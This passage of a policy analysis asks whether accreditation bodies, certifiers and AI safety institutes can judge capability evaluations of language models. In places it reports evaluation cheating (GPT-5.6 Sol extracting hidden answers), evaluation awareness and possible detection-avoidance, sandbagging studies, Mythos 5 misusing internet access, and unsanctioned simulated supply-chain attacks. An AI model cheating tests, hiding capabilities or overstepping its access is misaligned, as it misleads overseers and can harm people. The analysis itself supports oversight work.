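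In a normal proficiency test, one of the two figures would come from a trusted reference, so the organiser could tell which laboratory was wrong. Laboratories get such references through metrological traceability, an unbroken and documented chain of calibrations. A shop's scale, for example, may be checked against weights that a laboratory has compared with more accurate ones, and so on up to the kilogram.

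A test score has no unit of this kind. For such cases, ISO/IEC 17025 allows other references, including certified reference materials and clearly described methods that the field accepts as fit for purpose. A classifier that labels a picture as a cat or a dog produces a name rather than a quantity, and so does a grader that marks a task as solved or unsolved. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) discusses this problem for classifiers and cites ISO 33406, guidance from 2024 that advises producers of reference materials to follow the established traceability rules for such properties where possible. Germany's national metrology institute has set up a centre for AI and metrology (PTB, 2025), so measurement specialists are at least working on AI.

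The simplest solution is to make the method part of what the laboratory measures, as metallurgists do with hardness. A hardness figure depends on the shape of the tool that presses into the metal and on the force behind it, so engineers always state the scale and don't expect figures from two scales to match. Under this approach, Laboratories A and B are both right, because 60% with the basic tools and 74% with the better ones are different quantities. This would probably satisfy an assessor. It works for hardness because engineers can usually predict from a figure on one scale whether a part will wear out, but no comparable experience connects a score with basic tools to what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

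Laboratories could also share a fixed reference model that anyone can download and many teams have already tested. Each laboratory would run it before a new evaluation and check that it got the agreed score. If it didn't, the laboratory would know that its software or scoring had gone wrong. This would catch ordinary mistakes easily, but it wouldn't show whether the laboratory could elicit a different model's capabilities well, given how much the effect of a scaffold varied from model to model in Starace's study. Laboratories would also need to replace the reference tasks regularly, because frontier models have already saturated some well-known benchmarks.

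It would be more useful to test the laboratories on elicitation itself. Researchers already train models to have hidden objectives, behaviours or knowledge, to see whether others can uncover them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* lists several examples. The organiser of a proficiency test could send ten laboratories a model with a hidden ability, knowing how well it performs at full ability. A laboratory that reported 20% when the known figure was 70% would fail, and its customers would know not to rely on its low scores. The weakness of this test is that an ability researchers have hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to bring out than one nobody has looked for.

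Accreditation standards for such exercises already exist. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, a page by the French accreditation body, lists one for organisers of proficiency tests (ISO/IEC 17043) and another for producers of reference materials (ISO 17034). But apart from a few joint tests by governments, laboratories that measure the capabilities of language models have no regular comparisons to join. ISO/IEC 17025 requires comparisons only where they are available and appropriate, so a laboratory could be accredited without one. No one would then check how well it elicits a model's capabilities unless the assessor happened to be skilled at elicitation.

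### What accreditation bodies have accredited so far

Accreditation can work for AI testing when the task is narrow, as it does for biometric systems. The French accreditation body has accredited CLR Labs under ISO/IEC 17025, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. The laboratory measures how accurate face recognition is, and whether fake fingerprints, masks or doctored video can fool a system. Its accreditation lists the published standards the laboratory follows for each kind of test, so an assessor can check its work against them.

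These tests also have an elicitation problem. A laboratory that makes poor fake fingerprints will overestimate a scanner's security. The main standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, addresses this by requiring laboratories to report error rates separately for each kind of fake, so a good result against paper copies can't hide a poor one against silicone. Testers of language models could likewise report results separately for each scaffold. The comparison is limited, though, because a language model can do many things and a fingerprint scanner has only one job.

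In Korea, a research institute at Dong-Eui University added ISO/IEC TS 4213, a standard for measuring machine learning performance, to its accredited scope (Asia Business Daily, *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*). The standard mainly suits systems that sort things into fixed categories, so it is not enough to test a language model.

No laboratory appears to hold accreditation specifically for testing language models, but customers might mistake some services for accredited testing. BSI sells a performance assessment for language models and cites its three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a reason to buy it, but those cover audits of AI management, not tests of models. In China, CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform* announces a capability certificate for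 a car website's model, but such a certificate isn't evidence that anyone has accredited the laboratory for the test.

Other organisations also use the word "accreditation" for their schemes. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which was due to open in Singapore in the third quarter of 2026, recognises firms that test generative AI applications. It checks their technical claims against guidelines such as a government starter kit, and also reviews their finances and their commitment to doing business in Singapore. Recognition is free and lasts 12 months. CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity, launched a similar scheme in August for firms that test the security of systems built on language models, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026). Both schemes look directly at skills that a general accreditation might miss. But neither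 is run by a national accreditation body, so the worldwide arrangement and its peer evaluations don't cover them.

The best-known accreditation in AI safety so far went to NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware. On 22 June 2026 ANAB (2026) announced that it had accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, calling this its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that AI controls. But the accreditation dates from 2 January 2025, according to ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025), and by June of that year ANAB (2025) had already extended it to factory, robotic and agricultural systems.

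Despite its name, the lab is accredited as an inspection body, under ISO/IEC 17020, and not as a laboratory. Every entry in its scope of accreditation describes a review of documents. For AI in safety functions, the inspectors compare a partner's documents with two publications, one on AI in road vehicles and one on AI and functional safety. For most other subjects, they use NVIDIA's own safety manuals and requirements. The accreditation therefore isn't evidence that anyone at the lab has measured what a model can do. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* explains that the lab's certificates support, but don't replace, a later assessment by an outside agency.

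NVIDIA is inspecting products that run on its own platform, and it earns money when they sell. Its certificate of accreditation classes the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 uses this category for inspectors whose organisation may also design or supply the kind of item they inspect, provided that it separates the two activities. ANAB's announcement nevertheless has "independent assurance" in its headline, and NVIDIA describes the service as independent inspection, which would mislead a buyer who read only those descriptions. NVIDIA also refers to an international treaty behind the recognition of its certificates, but the arrangement is an agreement among accreditation bodies.

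Nobody knows better than NVIDIA how a robot maker should set up the safety features of NVIDIA's chips, and an accident caused by a bad installation would hurt NVIDIA too, so it has a motive to be strict about installation. But it has much less reason to report faults in the platform itself, and an inspection against NVIDIA's manuals can't show that the manuals left out something important. The certificate is therefore fairly good evidence that a partner followed NVIDIA's instructions, but weak evidence that the robot's AI is safe.

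ISO/IEC 17025 lets a company's internal laboratory apply for accreditation, as long as it identifies and manages the risks to its impartiality. An AI developer could therefore get its own evaluation team accredited to test its language models, and the word "accredited" on the test reports would not mean that an outsider had done the testing.

### Methods still in draft

ISO and IEC are writing a series of standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, which could eventually give laboratories a published method to follow. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), published in November 2025, explains how to apply general software testing standards to AI. Part 3, which was still a draft in 2026, covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence —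 Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, entered the work programme in April 2025. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), a separate report, came out in July 2026.

Part 8, which Singapore proposed, comes closest to a capability evaluation. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, it will cover benchmarks, red teaming and the interpretation of results for generative AI, but so far it is only a working group's draft. Enterprise Singapore, the government agency that promotes the standard, wants it to make test results more reproducible and comparable. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is helping to write it and expects it to address what makes a benchmark useful. Benchmark makers know a lot about this but have an interest in the answer.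 The title limits Part 8 to systems that turn a text prompt into a text reply, so it seems to leave out agents that use tools, where the choice of scaffold matters most.

China is further ahead in having a written test method. The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence — Large-scale model — Part 2* (2025) has set out metrics and methods for testing large models since 28 February 2025. The metrics fall under understanding and generation, and are closer to measuring general quality than dangerous abilities.

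A common method would make laboratories' results agree, but it could also make it harder to notice when they all underestimate a model. If Laboratories A and B had both followed a standard that prescribed the basic tools, both would have reported about 60%, and their proficiency score would have been close to zero. An accreditation body would have had every reason to be satisfied, even though the model could still have solved 74% of the tasks with better tools.

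A standard could instead specify a minimum effort. It might require testers to try at least five scaffolds, spend a minimum number of hours on each model, continue until further attempts stop raising the score, and report the best result along with everything they tried. Results would then differ more between laboratories, but each would be closer to what a determined user could achieve. ISO/IEC 17025 would allow this, since it requires methods to be fit for purpose, not to produce identical results. The accreditation body's assessor would then have to judge whether the laboratory had made a serious attempt with each scaffold or had added some only to reach the required number.

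## Do accreditors and certifiers have the people, access and speed to judge such tests?

To judge whether a laboratory made a serious attempt to elicit a model's full capabilities, an assessor needs to know what a serious attempt looks like and see what the testers did. Her knowledge also has to be recent, because the tools that brought out a model's best performance two years ago may be basic now. Accreditation bodies can hire people, but they have less control over access, which developers grant, and over how quickly models change.

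### The people

For its pilot on certifiers of AI management, UKAS set up a technical advisory committee to define good certification and hired specialists on contract. In September 2025, UKAS was witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

UKAS also advertised for a full-time manager to run these assessments. *Assessment Manager* lists strong working knowledge of a standard for certifiers, auditing experience and a broad knowledge of AI, but elsewhere describes an interest or background in AI only as "advantageous". A degree was desirable but not essential. The job board that carried the advert put the salary at $45,000, which is unlikely to attract many people who test frontier models for a living. The manager may not need that expertise, since the job is to coordinate the work and specialists can supply the knowledge. But the manager also picks the assessment team,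 and so decides whether to include a specialist.

DAkkS has an expert for AI and another for cybersecurity in its staff division for governance, research and innovation. Both worked on the study by Jacobs and colleagues, which warns that a body accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone isn't competent to assess technical systems. Certifiers of AI management systems are accredited under that standard plus the additional requirements in ISO/IEC 42006.

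Certifiers are looking for people too. TÜV UK, one of the first seven firms in the UKAS pilot, advertised for freelance lead auditors in its listing *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS) Lead Auditor*. ISO/IEC 42006 allows certifiers to use freelancers, but if the same freelancers work for several certifiers, there may be fewer experienced auditors than the number of accredited firms suggests.

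The available training is mostly about the standards. AIQI Consortium's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* is free and self-paced, and accreditation bodies from the Netherlands, Australia, Israel, Britain and Canada contributed to it. It is meant for certifiers' auditors, the assessors who check them and the companies being audited. It covers competence, impartiality, audit time and the audit process, but elicitation isn't among the listed topics. A shared course should reduce disagreements about what the standard means, but an assessor who learned about AI audits from the same course as the auditor will probably have the same gaps.

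NABCB, India's accreditation body, gives its assessors a *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which goes through the standard clause by clause. It will help them notice a certifier that sells advice to its audit clients, but it can't help with questions the standard doesn't cover.

UKAS expects its outside technical assessors to know their subject already. When it advertised for forensic science assessors, it wanted several years of practical experience and offered a course on the relevant accreditation standards, followed by at least two visits as an observer. This works well if the profession already exists, but the British government concluded that an AI assurance profession mostly doesn't exist yet.

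The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which covers audits, tests and other checks on AI systems. The sector employed an estimated 12,500 people, but firms reported difficulty finding staff with the full range of skills, and smaller ones struggled to keep them. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms trained their AI auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. It also found that governance audits depend more on skills such as leadership, while technical assessments need deeper knowledge of complex systems. A firm with capable governance auditors could therefore still lack anyone able to judge a capability evaluation.

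The UK government considered using accreditation to raise the quality of AI assurance, but decided that the market wasn't mature enough and chose to build up a profession first. The consortium doing this started work in June 2026, and its first-year tasks include a skills framework for AI assurance, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The framework will probably not be ready until mid-2027.

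On 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB, which certifies professionals, for its lead implementer and lead auditor certificates. Both certificates concern ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, although PECB (2026) says they are for people who implement and audit "AI systems".

### What European accreditation bodies have practised

EA held two workshops involving AI in May 2026. The one on 8 May, held with the European Commission, covered how the new Machinery Regulation affects lifts, including safety functions that run on AI. It was for accreditation bodies and notifying authorities, because the new rules affect what they should look for in a notified body. This workshop is the closest EA has come to training its members to assess AI assessors, although it also covered cybersecurity and digital instruction manuals.

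The workshop on 28 May was about how accreditation bodies can use AI in their own work. It followed two others in autumn 2025. Almost 200 people attended the first, according to European Accreditation's *Workshop organized by EA on AI and its use by NABs* (2025), and discussed which accreditation tasks a machine could do and where a human should have the final say. The second had 170 participants, according to European Accreditation, and the Latvian, Icelandic and Turkish accreditation bodies presented their own experiences there. UKAS and DAkkS have also published joint guidance on how certifiers and laboratories should use AI. Using AI in their own work teaches assessors something about it, but not how to judge a test of a model's abilities.

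European Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026) lists the training planned for the rest of the year, including a July session on the new standard for inspection bodies, refresher courses for peer evaluators in June, October and November, and a course for new evaluators in Rome from 1 to 3 December. None of the training is about accrediting the bodies that assess AI, and EA doesn't appear to have announced any on that subject since.

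EA has a lot of other work. Accreditation has a role in around 140 EU laws, in force or in preparation, according to Ísland.is' *EA General Assembly 20-21 November 2024*. In the first half of 2026 EA also had to prepare its members for new rules on methane, carbon imports, railways and cybersecurity. National bodies can train their own assessors in the meantime, as UKAS has begun to do, but they may then develop different ideas of competence in AI testing.

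### What outside evaluators get to see

METR's access to models is unusually well documented. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In September, METR (2026) published an assessment of how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could contribute to AI research. Three weeks later, METR (2026) considered whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up such research at Anthropic.

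METR's longest investigation was inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data they reviewed covered both released and unreleased models.

Other evaluators have had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have published. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. One example is Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tests whether models deceive or scheme.

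| Evaluator and subject | Time | What the evaluator had |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | The final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for OpenAI's own scaffold, answers to a questionnaire |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | The model with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview |
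| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | The model, on which METR ran five tasks |
| METR's work at Anthropic, according to Lorica | 11 weeks | Internal performance data, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, about 15 interviews |
| Apollo Research, according to miclchen, Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 12 days | Two early versions of the model |

Ten business days is half the appropriate minimum for most serious risks under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo expected the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. A laboratory that depended on the fee might find it harder to decline.

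Some conclusions depend on internal documents. Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August risk report, along with extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't normally have the data to form such a view.

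Access to a model's reasoning matters too. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being evaluated in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Nobody could have calculated either figure without seeing the reasoning. The drop is still hard to interpret. METR warns that future models with fewer visible faults may have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional test before release can't rule this out.

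This access comes with conditions. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of its Claude tests before METR approved them. OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in the eleven-week assessment, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it more confidential information and editorial independence earlier in the year than in previous exercises.

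### What a certifier gets to see

A certifier of AI management works from policies, records and interviews, without using the model. Firms in the wider assurance market often struggle to get the information they need, according to the UK government. Clients worry about trade secrets, and some fear that sharing too much will make their systems less secure. One possible solution is a secure environment in which an outsider can test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

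In some ways a certifier has a stronger position than METR. It has a contract, returns every year, and can refuse to grant a certificate, whereas METR gets access only when a developer agrees. But a client that disliked a certifier's demands for test records could switch to another certifier. The public would also learn less from a certifier's audit than from a METR evaluation, because METR publishes its reasoning and a certifier publishes little more than the certificate.

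### A standard takes longer to write than a benchmark lasts

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, the same month that the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems. The best model then scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as Latent Space reported. By then, scores were so close to the maximum that the benchmark could no longer separate the strongest models. Certifiers were still using ISO/IEC 42006's transitional rule for audit team leaders, which runs until the end of 2027.

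| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months |
| UKAS pilot, from six applicants to the first accreditation | 16 months |
| From ISO/IEC 42001 to the rules for auditing it | 19 months |
| From the EU's request for AI standards to the first one published | 41 months |
| Peer evaluation of an accreditation body | Every four years |
| ANAB's accreditation of a certifier | Up to five years |

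FrontierMath doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but tests that come closer to doing so are also becoming too easy to show a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do. To get one from testing alone, METR would have had to write more hard tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

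Even METR has trouble keeping up. It published five evaluations of unreleased or newly released models between 9 June and 9 November 2026, about one a month. The last, of Claude Mythos 5.2, reported observations from 23 September, and when METR (2026) published them, it referred readers to its newer assessment for a broader view. At that rate, METR would publish about 60 evaluations during a five-year accreditation cycle. The rate could rise, because METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, although the figure is very uncertain.

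A slow-changing standard is reasonable for audits of management. The advice to write a test plan and decide in advance what result would stop a release will still be good in 2030, and annual visits let a certifier notice changes in a company long before its certificate expires. But a judgement about a particular test goes out of date much faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. A three-year certificate for Pellworth has no such condition attached to the 12% score in the company's files.

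### Flexible scopes

Accreditation bodies already have a way to deal with methods that change quickly, called a flexible scope. The accreditation body assesses how a laboratory chooses, validates and approves its methods, and the laboratory can then add methods of the same general kind by itself. The laboratory keeps an up-to-date list of them, and assessors check a sample of the additions on their next visit. Under a fixed scope, the laboratory has to apply for an extension to add a method, and the accreditation body assesses the change first.

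A flexible scope would remove much of the delay for a laboratory that tests language models. The laboratory could replace a saturated set of tasks within weeks and immediately issue accredited results with the new set. Organisers of proficiency tests need similar freedom, since comparisons that use old tasks provide little information about new models. EA is drafting guidance on flexible scopes for these organisers.

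But if the laboratory validated the new tasks badly, an assessor might find out only a year later, after a dozen models had been tested. A laboratory that tests concrete can recall its reports and test new samples, but a corrected report on an AI model comes too late if the developer has already released the model for anyone to download because of a low score. So a flexible scope only works if the accreditation body can judge in advance whether the laboratory's own experts are good enough, and it still needs people who can make that judgement.

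A flexible scope of accreditation also doesn't normally let a laboratory use a new principle of measurement, and evaluators are being pushed towards new principles as models saturate existing tests. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier Claude model on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one difficult machine learning task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. Questionnaires and interviews aren't measurements, and even a flexible scope for testing would not cover them.

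Certifiers of AI management don't need flexible scopes, because their scope lists a standard and no test methods. A firm accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 can audit the developer of a new kind of model the week after the model's release, even if the firm's auditors have never used one.

### Recognising a good tester

The best reply from accreditation bodies is that their assessors only need to recognise competent testers, not be the best testers themselves, and that outside experts can help them. UKAS has sought independent technical assessors in subjects as different as hardness calibration, railway components, functional safety and the transport of dangerous goods. These assessors read documents, watch tests and advise the rest of the team.

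This reply is better than it may sound for capability evaluations, because spotting a poor test is much easier than running a good one. An expert on the accreditation body's team could doubt Pellworth's 12% score just by reading the test settings.

Other problems would be harder to see in a file. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, as it usually does, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A less careful laboratory could have reported 11 hours, with a correctly calculated range of 5 to 40 hours, and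 its paperwork would have been in order. The expert would have to ask how the laboratory detected cheating and how the result changed when it counted those attempts differently. She would also have to accept "we couldn't measure it" as a sign of competence, even though a laboratory's customers are paying for a number.

The accreditors' reply holds only if enough experts are available to do this work. Accreditation bodies need only a few. If an expert spent three days a year on each of the 19 certifiers in UKAS's first two groups, the work would take 57 days, about a quarter of one person's working year. Certifiers need far more experts because they have to judge each client. AI safety institutes and developers want the same people, and many of those with recent experience work for organisations that might one day apply for accreditation, so they could be assessing their employers' competitors.

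At UKAS, the assessment manager who picks the team must also know when to call an expert, but may not have a background in AI. A simple rule would help, such as sending an expert whenever a certifier has a client that trains its own models.

The expert sees the certifier's file. If the certifier agreed to do without Pellworth's prompts and transcripts, she has only the summary that the auditor read. Accreditation bodies could avoid this by sending her to the witnessed audit, where she can hear the auditor's questions and the testers' answers.

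She also needs to identify a requirement that the certifier or laboratory has broken. For laboratories, she can cite ISO/IEC 17025, which requires test methods to suit their purpose. For certifiers of AI management systems, she can cite only the general wording on technical knowledge in ISO/IEC 42006. The accreditors' reply is therefore strongest for accredited laboratories that test language models, but there don't appear to be any yet.

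## What do AI safety institutes do that accreditation bodies do not?

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes that test advanced language models, while accreditation bodies have had little chance to judge such tests. The institutes try to bring out each model's best performance and sometimes publish the results. They don't certify or accredit anyone, and none of them seems to hold an accreditation for this work.

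### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is a directorate of the government department for science and technology, so its staff work for a minister. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Access depends on voluntary agreements, which AISI had with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere by the end of 2025 and with Microsoft from May 2026.

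AISI's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the American centre's budget is $10 million, one-eighth of AISI's. If that is right, AISI's budget is about $80 million a year. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI pays less than the private sector but attracts strong technical staff.

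Much of UK AISI's published work is about how tests go wrong. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 study that found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another study, raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. A third compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. An accreditation body's assessor could use these findings when questioning a laboratory, for example to ask whether Pellworth's testers got their 12% only because they stopped the model too early.

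AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House dropped the request after 17 days, and developers could again share models early without going against the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

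Nobody has reported that the interruption had anything to do with the quality of AISI's tests. AISI also had nobody to appeal to, whereas a certifier that loses its accreditation can challenge the decision. Some of AISI's work continued, and on 28 September it published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

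AISI also had a failure of its own, which it disclosed in August. Mythos 5 had misused its internet access during a test, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the British government.

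This is roughly what ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a laboratory that finds defective work, and AISI was more open about it than most laboratories would be. But AISI decided for itself when the corrections were good enough. At an accredited laboratory, an outside assessor would later have read the file and could have disagreed.

### The American centre

The American counterpart is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

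The centre also has duties that fit poorly with testing. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. A foreign regulator would have reason to consider these duties when reading its evaluations of American models.

In April the government hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise CAISSI's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

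The same story reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which Congress had begun asking about in August. That was no longer quite right by December, when NIST was listing an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and guidance on handling incidents during testing. It was also taking comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much AI helps a person do something.

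But every model assessment on the list since the centre's 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model. The last one of an American model is the pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1, which the centre carried out with AISI in December 2024. CAISI may well test American models without publishing the results, but then the public can't learn anything from them.

Some national security testing has moved elsewhere. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. Developers who take part give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency sets the standards for these tests and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority because nobody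 outside has the expertise and access to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded independent research centres assess the standards. The White House finalised a broader voluntary testing framework in August, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The bodies in the accreditation chain may lack the skill to check a cyber evaluation, but they would not let one official both write and mark the test.

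### A joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to let anyone download the weights by 27 July. NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One part of the test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and testers record how far it gets. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest downloadable model for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

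The other part was a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

Those counts are small. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with about 35% to 93%. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence of the gap. NIST also notes that the network had no active defenders and that testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. NIST based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

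The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure the most these models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units in which models read and write text. AISI has found that models can do more when given more computing power, so Kimi K3 might do better with a higher limit.

No accreditation procedure could have produced this result in a week, because ANAB's public comment period for a new applicant alone takes longer. But the assessment doesn't include a verdict on whether Moonshot should release the weights, and neither institute could have stopped a release. The assessment also gives one shared set of results, so it doesn't show whether the British and American teams would have got the same numbers working separately.

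### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU is the exception to this voluntary testing. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build on. It has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Office can evaluate a model if the documents supplied aren't enough to tell whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers.

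If the Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI and CAISSI have no such powers. A developer that ignored them would suffer bad publicity at most.

The Office has less of a testing record than the other two. No evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public yet, and the Act doesn't require one before a model goes on sale. The Office's main evidence on most models will therefore be what developers send it, including tests they ran or paid for. Its power to evaluate models matters partly because developers who know the Office could rerun a test have a reason not to submit a poor one.

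### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

The tests that developers submit follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was finished in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused at the time, but developers that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those with systemic risk.

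The chapter requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to the developers' own tests. A developer may skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

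An evaluator qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It knows the area of risk well and has technical skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has suitable information security.
- It has agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

The code's first condition for evaluators is more relevant here than anything in ISO/IEC 42006 because it is about evaluating models. But it doesn't specify years of experience or a number of tests, and the developer initially decides whether an evaluator meets it. Unlike a notified body, the evaluator doesn't need to be designated by a public authority, although the AI Office could object to the developer's decision afterwards.

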